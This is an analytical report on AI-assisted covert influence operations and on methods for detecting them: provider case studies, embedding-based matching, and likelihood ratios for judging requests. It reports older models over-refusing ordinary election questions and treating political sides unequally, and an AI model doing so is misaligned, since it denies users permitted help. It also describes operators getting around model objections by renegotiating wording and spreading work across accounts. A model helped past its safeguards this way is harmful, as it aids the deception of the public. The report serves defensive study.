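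A request to write comments can also be hard to find among an account's other work. Much of the material in "Stop News", which appeared to be the work of a Russian marketing company, had no political content. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) reports that the English articles were mostly about news, sport and culture in the UK, and the French ones often about music and culture in Africa. They were mixed with attacks on Ukraine, on British support for it and on France's organisation of the Olympics. The articles appeared on websites made to look like British or African news outlets. The operation also wrote promotional text in Russian for businesses around St Petersburg, including the welcome page of a renovation company that had no apparent part in the deception.

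The operation's harmless articles may have helped it more than its political ones. Its accounts on X had few followers, but its supposedly British news brands announced "information partnerships" with a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian group of chambers of commerce. These partners published the arrangements on their own websites, which would have given readers who found the news sites that way some reason to trust them. OpenAI could not tell how the operators had obtained the partnerships or what they hoped to gain.

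### The American cases

Like Russia, China and Iran, the United States has used this method. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes how the US military used fake accounts from spring 2020 to mid-2021 to turn people in other countries against Chinese vaccines and medical aid. In the Philippines, accounts posing as Filipinos used the Tagalog slogan *China ang virus* ("China is the virus"). Other accounts told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law might therefore forbid them.

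This is one message with a different argument for each audience, which any campaign manager would call localization. The pork claim was also very weak. Sinovac, which made the main Chinese vaccine in the Philippines, said its product contained no pork, and many Islamic authorities held that Muslims could take a vaccine with gelatin because it would save lives. But even a sound argument would have come from a false source. Filipinos might have weighed a warning about Chinese vaccines differently if they had known it came from a military rival of China.

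Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) analyses a related set of pro-Western campaigns that Twitter and Meta had removed that summer. The material spanned almost five years and targeted Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and several Arabic-speaking countries. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the accounts linked the war to each region's concerns.

| Audience | What the accounts argued | Who appeared to be speaking |
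|---|---|---|
| Filipinos | The virus came from China, so nobody should trust its vaccine | Filipinos |
| Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East | China's vaccine contains pork gelatin | Ordinary users unconnected to the US military |
| Central Asians | The war in Ukraine brings food shortages, and Russia may threaten its other neighbours next | Independent regional news outlets and their staff |
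| Iranians | Support for Russia's war is wrong and will harm Iran's economy | Iranians, often women, and independent outlets |
| Afghans | Russian troops behave like the militias that Iran backs in Syria | Invented individuals, including an Afghan man |

The operators in the last three rows adapted their material more deeply than those in most of the AI-assisted cases, and they did it without a chatbot. Some of their translations were poor, though. Intergazeta, a sham outlet for Central Asia, translated English sources into Russian so literally that the text didn't sound native. Other pages published Russian translations of US embassy press releases, which the embassies could have published themselves, so the pages added only a false appearance of independence.

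The timing of the posts was clearer evidence of coordination than their wording. Accounts for Central Asia, Afghanistan and the Middle East almost always posted in the first second of a minute, and those in the first two groups tended to post every 15 or 30 minutes. Real users in the same country may share opinions and even phrases, but they don't all post at the same second of the minute throughout the day. A charity that openly schedules its posts could show the same pattern, so here too the problem was that the accounts claimed to be unconnected.

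The evidence about who ran the two American campaigns is stronger for the vaccine campaign. Reuters interviewed former officials and found at least 300 accounts that matched their descriptions. It also reviewed an internal document from X, which had used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 accounts to the US military's Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. A senior defence official acknowledged the secret propaganda against China's vaccine. For the other campaign, Graphika and Stanford didn't have the platforms' technical data. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta listed the United States, but neither platform named an organisation. Reuters later reported that the Stanford researchers had flagged some of the accounts that the military ran.

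Reuters could not determine how many people saw the vaccine posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. Only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated by June 2021, but this could have had other causes. An earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine had made many people wary, and Sinovac's vaccine had reached the country only in March.

In the network that Graphika and Stanford examined, the average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. This isn't a controlled comparison, because open and covert accounts may have had different topics and budgets. Still, it suggests that a campaign can find an audience without hiding its sender. Anthropic similarly found that the widest real audiences in its own cases came through state media outlets with established channels,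 such as FM radio and television.

### What the requests revealed

The US military's vaccine campaign ended before ChatGPT existed, so all the evidence about it came from officials, platforms and published posts. For the later operations, AI companies could also read what the operators asked the models to write.

| Case | What the requests showed | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| French agency (GTG-54002) | A fixed format for automatic publishing; opposite slants on one story | Shared hosting, registration dates, near-simultaneous articles, journalists who didn't exist |
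| Iranian institutions (GTG-34001) | Users' employers and roles; campaign plans; posts that should seem foreign or independent | Public records that confirmed the users' roles; channels that carried the content |
| Influence-as-a-service | Stored personas; decisions to like, share or comment; replies in each persona's language | Little that Anthropic has published; the clients remain unknown |
| Stop News | Articles, comments and images in three languages, many with no politics | Leads from Meta; sites posing as news outlets; local partnerships |
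| Fish Food | Russian prompts; seven tweets at once; a list of services for clients | Six X accounts with no declared tie to Rybar |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments from "Americans" of varied backgrounds; a report on avoiding detection | X accounts that posted the comments |
| Tech and Tariffs | Bulk orders for comments; the phrase "water army"; no Xi in the cartoons | New accounts with few followers, and their links to a second network |

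Much of the strongest evidence in the middle column comes from what users revealed about themselves. The Iranian users hid their location with VPNs but named their institutions in conversation and left official branding in the footers of their documents. The Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to translate Rybar's services for prospective clients and to edit a proposal for election interference, apparently in Africa. Without those requests, OpenAI would have seen only a Russian speaker asking for tweets in English, which an exporter's marketing department might also do.

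The texts themselves were most revealing when the user asked for a false identity, as in the Iranian and influence-as-a-service cases. In other cases, investigators needed to see how the text was used after the model wrote it. They matched posts word for word, checked when accounts were created, or found that two supposedly separate sites shared a server. Some investigations began with outside leads. OpenAI began looking into Stop News and No Bell after receiving information from Meta. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing propaganda for a local radio station.

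Somebody detected each of these cases and chose to publish it. Anthropic says it selected its 2025 examples because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, which a case with ambiguous evidence would not have done well. The published record therefore probably contains too many careless operators and too few who ordered each text separately and never mentioned their employer. It also leaves out operators who ran a model on their own computers. Selection may also partly explain the low reach of many of these operations, since an AI company can close an account before the operation has built an audience.

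The reports also don't include the number of users who looked suspicious but turned out to be translators, novelists or campaign staff. They can show that operators who were caught often ordered comments in bulk, but not how often honest clients do the same.

The published cases also don't show which governments use the method most. Anthropic's 2026 report lists nine influence operations, which originated in Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and none in the United States. But Reuters reports that in February 2024 General Dynamics IT, the main contractor for the vaccine campaign, won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services to the US military. An internal Pentagon audit had criticised the company's earlier work for not hiding the origin of the fake accounts well enough.

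## Can the same message be recognised across languages and accounts?

Software can often recognise a translated message by comparing meanings instead of words. In the most informative recent test, it found busy campaigns that mixed Russian and English but did poorly on quiet ones. A match shows only that two texts have similar meanings. News agencies, ministries and open campaigns also publish the same text in many languages, so investigators need other evidence to show that somebody is hiding a connection.

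### Why matching words fails

The simplest way to find a repeated message is to look for words or phrases that two texts share. Suppose the grain appeal contains the German sentence *Die Quote würde einen Laib Roggenbrot um 20 Cent verteuern* ("The quota would add 20 cents to a loaf of rye bread"). A literal Polish version could be *Kwota podniosłaby cenę bochenka chleba żytniego o 20 centów*. The two sentences share only the number 20, and they would not share even that if a Polish writer converted the cents into groszy.

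In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) compared the 100 most frequent three-word phrases from each of six Telegram channels. For each pair of channels, they divided the number of phrases on both lists by the number on either list, which gives 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical lists. The highest score was 0.12, for two channels that cover the same wars in English. Rybar, which writes in Russian, averaged about 0.003 against the other channels. Because the method matches wording rather than meaning, Rybar would have scored just as low if its staff had written every English post.

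The low figure also distorted the paper's coordination score, which combines phrase overlap, bursts of posting, range of vocabulary and similarity of meaning. Rybar scored lowest of the six channels for all six sets of events, although its posts were usually the most alike in meaning. Wartranslated, a channel that translates reports from the front in Ukraine, scored highest for one set. The researchers had no confirmed cases to check the score against. A covert network could lower its score by having each account post in a different language.

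### How embeddings compare meanings

A multilingual embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, built so that translations of one text get similar numbers. *Lost in Translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how one such model, LaBSE, learns to produce them. In part of its training, the model predicts words missing from a sentence. In another part, it is given a sentence joined to its translation, with words missing from both, so it can use the Polish half, for example, to predict a missing German word. This pushes the model towards representing a sentence and its translation similarly.

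To measure how close two texts are, a program computes the cosine similarity of their lists, *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *a*, and |*b*| is the same for *b*. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score around 0.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses lists of three illustrative values to show the calculation. Suppose the German sentence about rye bread has the list (2, 1, 2).

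| Polish text | Its list | Similarity to the German sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translation, with the rye loaf and 20 cents | (2, 2, 1) | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Localized version, with pig feed and 85 groszy | (2, −1, 2) | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| A football report | (2, −2, −1) | 0/9 = 0 |

For the literal translation, the top of the fraction is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. Each list's squares add up to 9, and the square root of 9 is 3, so the bottom is 3 × 3 = 9. The score is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the program links texts that score at least 0.85, it finds the literal translation but misses the localized one. A cut-off of 0.75 would link both, but also more texts that merely discuss the same subject.

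Ordinary localization can hide a match as effectively as a deliberate attempt to avoid detection. The comparison is also weak evidence of who is speaking, because replacing the alliance's name with a baker's probably wouldn't change the numbers much.

Embeddings don't completely remove the effect of language either. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared posts from different channels, average similarity ranged from 0.14 to 0.31. The lowest values were for Rybar paired with English-language channels, which they attribute to the language gap.

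Another approach is to translate everything into one language first. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a shared test, gave research teams 28,000 social media posts and 206,000 claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The teams had to find the claim that matched each post, sometimes in another language. *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) used only English translations because the original texts gave worse results in early trials. *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) used both the original and the translation. These systems match claims regardless of who makes them, so a good result in this test doesn't show that a system can find accounts working together.

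### From similar sentences to groups of accounts

To find such accounts, researchers combine many matches with information about who posted what and when. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, a later paper, link two posts from different channels if their similarity is at least 0.85 and they appeared within six hours of each other. For each pair of channels, they then calculate the strength of the tie:

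*w* = *c* / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

In this formula, *c* is the number of matching pairs of posts, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches get 100/2,000, or 0.05. Two small channels with 100 posts each and 40 matches get 40/100, or 0.4. Without the division, the large news channels ranked highest in early tests, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. A channel's final score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

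Researchers can also link accounts by the web domains and hashtags they share. In *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations*, Yi (2025) combined these links with text similarity, using 588,839 English tweets and the same number of Spanish tweets about the 2024 US election. Spanish tweets were generally more alike, so Yi set the similarity cut-off at 0.95 for Spanish and 0.90 for English. Even with the stricter cut-off, the Spanish text network had 14,280 links among 1,100 accounts, compared with 4,058 among 754 in English. A cut-off that works for one language may produce too many matches in another.

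Yi built a separate network for each language, so the study compares two groups of users and doesn't follow messages from one language to the other. It came out of a two-week research hackathon and had no confirmed cases to check its results against. The study's "drivers" of information operations are the best-connected accounts, and some may simply be enthusiastic supporters of a candidate.

Plain text matching can still find a lot of coordinated posting within one language. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied posts that X had labelled as Japanese but that came from accounts writing mostly in Chinese. They removed emoji, links and spaces, then looked for wordings that several accounts posted repeatedly. The most frequent wording then accounted for 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before the cleaning. In all,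 they found 734,173 coordinated accounts with about 495 million posts. X had suspended 97% of these accounts, compared with 22% in a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts.

Only 0.038% of the coordinated posts, about 190,000, made political claims. Most of the rest were offers of easy money, empty stock phrases, compliments and remarks about everyday subjects. Spam is therefore the first explanation to consider for a coordinated network on X, before an influence operation. But the figure doesn't measure how much covert activity is political, because Ichikawa and colleagues excluded accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese and their method misses campaigns that vary their wording. They could have missed the hashtag campaign against Takaichi for either reason.

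### A test with known answers

Real data seldom shows which accounts are working together, so *TeleTwin* inserted campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels into two-week samples of real posts from up to 195 public Telegram channels. An AI model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel, plus one or four posts pushing a fictional claim. In some campaigns, half the invented channels were in Russian and half in English. Nobody published the invented posts.

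The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 1.00 is perfect, and 0.50 is no better than chance.

| What the method looks for | Conditions that suit it | Conditions that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same time | Within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
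| Similar wording | Reworded posts with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning (embeddings) | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

Embeddings detected the campaigns in two languages as easily as those in one, provided each channel posted the claim four times a day. This is good evidence that translation alone no longer hides a campaign that posts often, at least between Russian and English. Model developers have had plenty of text in both languages to train on, so the result may not hold for less common languages.

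The bottom right-hand figures make the program seem more effective than it was. In the quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, and often none. To catch eight of ten campaign channels in the hardest case, the program also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 30. The researchers didn't test a quiet campaign in two languages, which would probably be at least as hard to find.

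The error rate also differed between groups. In that hardest case, the program wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some groups are too small for precise percentages. A plausible cause of the pattern is that channels relaying the same agencies or official outlets publish similar posts. A platform that removed accounts on this basis would silence some political communities more than others for repeating public news.

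Investigators may do better when they already know part of a network. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (2024) reports on two networks that posted about political subjects, including the war in Ukraine. A detector based on embeddings of the networks' texts outperformed human moderators by 11.6%. It could start from the behaviour of propaganda accounts the researchers had already found, but investigators of a new operation often have no such accounts to start from.

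### Innocent reasons for a match

*Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026), a study of news about Venezuela, treats similar posts from the same hour or day only as "coordination candidates". News channels can publish nearly identical text at about the same time because they are reporting the same event. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 papers, likewise includes protests, boycotts and emergency messages from public institutions among the uses of coordination.

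| Why the texts match | What an investigator can look for |
|---|---|
| The outlets used the same news agency | A credit to the agency, and the agency's original report |
| They quoted an official statement | The statement on a ministry's or embassy's own site |
| They belong to one open campaign | The same sender's name, or links between the language versions |
| People passed the claim on | Earlier posts, and wording that changes along the way |
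| A hidden sender supplied the texts | Shared servers or payments, and accounts that falsely claim to be independent |

Close timing alone doesn't show that articles belong to an influence operation, even when they appear as close together as the French agency's on the DRC. In the *TeleTwin* data, half of forwarded posts on real channels appeared within about two hours of the original, and one in ten within about two minutes.

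Ordinary sharing is the hardest explanation to rule out, because it may leave no agency credit or official statement to find. Quelle and colleagues grouped 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages by meaning, using a similarity cut-off of 0.875. Between March 2020 and March 2022, 11.7% of the fact-checks covered a claim that another fact-check also covered. About 34% of these repeated claims appeared in more than one language, though four-fifths of the multilingual ones stayed within a single language family.

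These figures are only a rough guide to how often claims cross languages innocently. The researchers didn't establish who started each claim, so some may have come from influence operations. Much of the world also shared the same rumours during the pandemic. "Pfizer" was the word most typical of claims that crossed languages, while "law" and "government" were more typical of those that didn't. The share of repeated fact-checks also depended heavily on the cut-off, falling from about 32% at 0.8 to 7% at 0.9.

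Claims tend to change as people repeat them. Within the groups, the average similarity between versions that weren't directly linked fell from 0.80 to 0.73 over a year. If five unconnected people in five countries gave the same precise price for bread on the same day, they would be more likely to have a common source than if they only shared a general worry about the price. But that source could be a newspaper article they had all read.

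AI models may make innocent matches more common. *TeleTwin* also tests its methods in a simulation where one model wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. These posts were so similar that the typical coordination score was about 40 times higher than among real channels, and embeddings did little better than chance at finding the campaigns. People use different models and read different news, so the effect should be smaller on an actual platform.

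Some of the simulated channels had also picked up the campaign's claim and restated it, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign. A real baker who read version B and repeated its argument could be flagged in the same way.

An AI company could compare texts across its own logs and connect the five grain appeals even if the alliance had ordered each in a separate conversation. The same comparison would also connect the work of any honest translator who starts a new conversation for each language.

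### What "the Svetofor coalition" reveals

A translation sometimes contains traces of its original language. The supposed expert institute in OpenAI's August 2026 case called itself the International Burke Institute and gave a street address in Israel. An article about Germany on its website referred to "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the coalition of social democrats, liberals and greens that Germans call the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. An English or German speaker would be unlikely to use the word, so OpenAI concludes that the article was probably a machine translation of a Slavic original.

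The word is strong evidence of the source language, but it doesn't prove that the language was Russian, that the author lived in Russia or that anyone meant to deceive. Israel has many Russian speakers, and a real institute there could openly publish a poor translation of an article by one of them. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute in article submissions and at conferences, but it could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

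The case for deceit rests on other evidence. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the site attributed it to an Australian professor of food science and used her photograph. The operators' instruction to ChatGPT to hide linguistic signs of their Russian origin also suggests deceit.

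Traces of another language are stronger evidence of deception when they conflict with the speaker's claimed identity. One of the related Telegram channels, American Observer, posed as an American outlet, but its profile offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A site that said its authors wrote in Russian could make the same mistake without misleading readers about its origin. Honest translators also make odd mistakes, as in Amnesty's example of a drone that became a "dungeon" in translation.

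Better AI translation will remove many of these traces. The article about the Svetofor coalition did not come from OpenAI's models, and a current model would very probably have written "traffic-light coalition". Investigators who rely on such translation errors will increasingly catch only operators who are careless or have poor tools.

An accurate translation preserves the original's order of arguments, unusual comparisons and factual mistakes. If the German grain appeal gave the wrong date for the vote in Parliament, accurate Polish and Romanian versions would repeat it. The shared mistake would suggest a common source, though not necessarily a hidden one. Embeddings match texts best when the meaning stays the same, so an accurate translation can be easier to match with its original, though it may reveal less about the writer's native language.

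AI writing can have a recognisable style. In the *TeleTwin* simulation, a program that looked only at short sequences of letters separated AI-written posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96 in both English and Russian. But it detected only that a model had written the text, which would also be true of a charity's AI translation.

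## How strongly does each feature of a request point to an influence operation?

Before anyone publishes the grain appeals, an AI model has no posts to compare and has to judge the request itself. The strongest sign of an influence operation is a demand to hide that several texts share a source. A different invented resident for each language is a weaker sign, and it counts only if the public will take the residents for real people. Many languages, local detail and a political subject are almost no evidence of an influence operation.

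### Ranking the features

A feature's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs in influence operations than in legitimate work. A feature that appears in every operation is still useless as evidence if it also appears in all legitimate work.

The ratio also depends on which legitimate work goes into the comparison. The right comparison is with charities, parties, trade groups and companies that also want persuasive texts for several countries, because a model might wrongly suspect them. Any request for a political appeal is unusual compared with all of Claude's traffic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which describes a tool Anthropic uses to group conversations by topic, reports that building websites and apps alone accounted for over 10% of a sample of a million conversations. But app developers don't belong in the comparison, since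 nobody would mistake their requests for those of an influence operation such as Doppelganger.

Nobody has published measured ratios for these features, so the order below is a judgement based on the known cases.

| Rank | Feature | Weight | Common honest reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A demand that the texts seem unconnected, or that their origin stay hidden | Very strong | Real authors in danger; training material |
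| 2 | A different named resident for each language | Strong, if the public will take them as real | Drama, placeholders |
| 3 | Output formatted for separate accounts | Moderate | One organisation with several national accounts |
| 4 | First-person claims of local experience | Moderate to weak | Statements drafted for real supporters |
| 5 | No stated sender | Weak | Clients seldom introduce themselves |
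| 6 | Political subject | Almost none | Open campaigning |
| 7 | Many languages | Almost none | An audience in many countries |
| 8 | Cultural adaptation | Almost none | Good translation |

Cultural adaptation is the weakest sign of an influence operation because honest organisations often do it better than covert ones. For example, Farm Radio's team in Tamale changed the names and the drum, while Spamouflage launched a hashtag in stiff Japanese. A very well adapted request might be slightly more likely to come from a charity.

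The number of languages is nearly as uninformative. The French agency's fake newsrooms published in about 20 languages, but European Citizens' Initiatives appear in 24. Some operations use only one language. Anthropic describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 fabricated news stories, all in Bengali, for rural supporters of one party.

A model that treated politics as suspicious would mostly inconvenience voters. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models with 2,200 requests from an imaginary disinformation campaign and 50 ordinary questions about elections. Most models complied with most of the campaign's requests. Of the three that refused most often, two (Llama 2 and Gemma) also refused some of the ordinary questions,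 and all three were more likely to refuse to write as a right-wing resident than as a left-wing one. These models are now old, but the results show that a crude rule about politics can block harmless questions and treat one side worse than the other.

Newer models do much better on clear cases. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests to write campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with one mistake.

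A missing sender is also weak evidence, because a freelance translator who asks for a text in Polish has no reason to explain who commissioned it. The evidence is stronger when the client deliberately keeps the sender out. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the user had Claude write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that kept any mention of the UAE out of both speeches. Such an instruction belongs at the top of the table, with the demand to hide the origin.

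First-person claims of local experience also occur in novels, plays and statements for real members, so a single line such as "I have baked rye bread for nineteen years" is weak evidence of an influence operation. The source of the details is more informative. If the client writes, "Anna has run her bakery since 2007 and wants to mention her flour bills," Anna probably exists. If the client asks the model to make up the bakery, the nineteen years and the flour bills, the experience isn't real, but that doesn't establish how the client will use the text.

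A request to format text for separate accounts is weak evidence of an influence operation. The Kenyan operator in Anthropic's report ordered batches of exactly 50 tweets with counted characters, sometimes with a button for copying them all at once. But the same person also used this template for shops, with a link in every fifth post. According to OpenAI, the operators of Data Center Bandwagon asked ChatGPT to arrange data for worksheets and to write code that would log in to several platforms automatically. Amnesty also keeps its language versions in one spreadsheet. Fifty columns headed with the names of private individuals need an explanation that a column headed "Amnesty Germany" does not.

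A set of invented residents, one per language, is stronger evidence of an influence operation than a single invented witness. An organisation with real supporters usually has their names and some idea of what they want to say, and it is unlikely to find someone in each of five countries who makes the same argument with the same figure. But a play's cast list could look identical to the list of speakers in version B, so this feature is evidence of deception only when the intended audience won't know the speakers are fictional.

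A demand to hide the common source is more direct evidence of deception. The Kenyan operator told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous grassroots comments rather than a coordinated campaign. In the UAE case, internal reports described the apparent "independence" of a network of some 300 social media accounts as its "greatest strategic asset". Honest campaigners seldom benefit from such secrecy, and usually want people to notice that their supporters in different countries are working together.

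Some common instructions resemble this demand but are much weaker evidence. Students and copywriters ask for texts that don't sound machine-written, and so did the Russian operator behind the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic. A client may want varied wording only to avoid boring people. Either instruction becomes strong evidence when the client specifies something that readers or platforms must not find out, such as that one office wrote all five appeals.

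### Working out the odds

Suppose 10,000 accounts each ask a model for one political text in five languages, and 20 of the accounts belong to influence operations. This rate and the others in the calculation are assumptions.

Suppose also that 60% of the operations ask for a separate invented resident in each language, compared with 1% of the other accounts. Then 12 operations and about 100 other accounts make this request. With no other evidence, the chance that such a request comes from an operation is 12 in 112, or about 11%.

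Suppose that among the accounts that asked for residents, 50% of the operations and 2% of the others also demand that nobody notice the common source. That leaves 6 operations and 2 others, so the chance that one of these accounts is an operation is now 6 in 8, or 75%.

The same calculation in odds starts at 20:9,980, or about 1:499. The residents have a likelihood ratio of 60/1 = 60, and the demand has a ratio of 50/2 = 25:

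1:499 × 60 × 25 = 1,500:499, or about 3:1

| An account comes under suspicion if it asks for | Operations caught | Operations missed | Others wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One political text in five languages | 20 | 0 | 9,980 |
| The same, with invented residents | 12 | 8 | About 100 |
| The same, with residents and a demand to hide the common source | 6 | 14 | 2 |

Most of the clients the last rule flags are running influence operations, but it misses 70% of the operations. Relaxing it to catch six more operations would also flag about 98 more innocent clients.

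The results also depend heavily on the base rate, the share of accounts that belong to operations before any further feature is considered. The next table changes only that share.

| Operations among 10,000 accounts (assumed) | Chance after a request for residents | Chance after the demand as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 94% |
| 20 | 11% | 75% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 23% |

With only two operations in 10,000, even a client who wants both invented residents and a hidden common source is more likely innocent than not. The wording of the request is the same in all three rows, so a provider with outside information can reach a stronger conclusion than the model. Anthropic began investigating the Kenyan case after OpenAI passed on a tip about suspicious activity. Operations should be much more common among accounts that fit such a tip than among accounts in general.

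### Why the second rates depend on the first feature

The 50% and 2% are rates among accounts that have already asked for invented residents. Rates for all 10,000 accounts would give the wrong answer because the two features tend to occur together. A client who hasn't asked for invented residents seldom needs to ask for the residents to seem unconnected, and a teacher who wants to show students a realistic fake network may ask for both.

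Suppose that 7 of the 20 operations and 5 of the 9,980 other accounts demand a hidden source, whether or not they ask for residents. These assumed numbers include the 6 operations and 2 others from the calculation above. The overall rates are then 35% and 0.05%. Applying them to the 12 operations and 100 others that ask for residents would predict 4.2 operations and 0.05 innocent accounts. The chance of an operation would then appear to be 99% instead of 75%, and the chance that a suspect is innocent would appear to be about one in 85 instead of one in four. The error comes from treating the two features as independent, when 2% of the other accounts that ask for residents also demand a hidden source, compared with 0.05% of the other accounts overall.

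The demand ranks above the residents because it is a stronger sign on its own, although its ratio in the calculation was only 25 and theirs was 60. With the same numbers, the demand alone would pick out 7 operations and 5 others, a 58% chance of an operation, whereas the residents alone give 11%. The demand adds less when it comes second because a request for residents has already revealed part of the same plan.

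### What the public data leave out

No public data give real values for these rates. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but this total covers violations of all its policies, including the one on where people may use Claude. Even a count of bans for election-related activity could mislead. When Tamkin and colleagues reviewed such activity before the 2024 US elections, most of what Anthropic removed was general campaigning, which its rules prohibited at the time.

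Company tests don't supply the base rate either. Half of the 600 prompts in Anthropic's election test were harmful because the company chose that proportion. The test is also too small to rule out the number of false alarms in the calculation above. A model that makes no mistakes on 300 legitimate prompts could still have a true error rate of up to about 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms among 9,980 innocent accounts. Results were worse in simulated conversations that followed an influence operation step by step, where Sonnet responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 94%.

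A provider could estimate the real rates by drawing a random sample of accounts with similar requests and investigating each one. If 0.2% belonged to operations, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two such accounts. The investigators would also need to find out what the other clients did with their texts, many of which would never appear in public. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* describes a related problem on social media, where a correct judgement would require knowing the user's intention, which the platform cannot observe.

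### False alarms and missed operations

Research on social media shows how quickly a program's false alarms increase on unfamiliar cases. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a program to recognise coordination among Twitter accounts, for instance by checking whether two accounts posted the same hashtag within a minute. They used four ordinary groups (members of the US Congress, British MPs, security researchers and randomly chosen users) and ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states.

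When the program had already seen a campaign's earlier activity, about 98% of its alarms were correct. With campaigns and groups it hadn't seen, 60% were correct in a test with one campaign for every three ordinary groups, and 28% in a test with one for every nine. The change in proportion alone would have lowered 60% to about 34%, so part of the drop to 28% probably came from training on two campaigns instead of five. At the 1:499 ratio assumed in the grain example, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

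Several of the worst errors occurred when real politicians reacted to the same event. The program mistook members of Congress for a disinformation campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address, and it made the same mistake with British MPs around Remembrance Sunday. Both groups were coordinating, or at least doing the same thing at once, but their names and positions were public.

Programs that monitor AI conversations also flag harmless requests and miss real violations. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety filters often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, apparently because CVs contain so much personal information. The filters also flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do, but often missed translations of sexually explicit texts that broke the rules. None of these examples concerns influence operations, but the last one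 suggests that filters can miss a problem in a translation request that they would catch in a request for original writing.

A single request can also look innocent because the operator has learned what to leave out. Anthropic reports that when Claude objected to parts of the Malaysian election platform, the user negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. If a model saw only the revised request in a new conversation, it would have less reason to be suspicious than if it had seen the original.

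Some evidence appears only when accounts are compared. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together. Even a provider may see very little of a large operation. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI had evidence of only one ChatGPT account in the Chinese operation that targeted Takaichi, although the user's reports described hundreds of staff.

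### Six hard cases

Each of these requests could match one from an influence operation or, in the last case, one from an honest translator. The decisions assume the fact in the right-hand column is true.

| Request | Decision | Fact that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A radio drama recast for six countries | Localization | Listeners know it is a play and can find out who made it |
| Placeholder testimonials for a web design | Ordinary design work | Real testimonials will replace them before the site opens |
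| Articles by exiles under pseudonyms | Legitimate publishing | Each name belongs to a real person with the experience described |
| Template letters for members | Legitimate advocacy | Each member can read the letter and decide whether to send it |
| Fake posts for a media-literacy course | Legitimate teaching | Students receive them labelled as invented examples |
| Plain translations, with false speakers added elsewhere | Influence operation | The published versions have speakers who don't exist |

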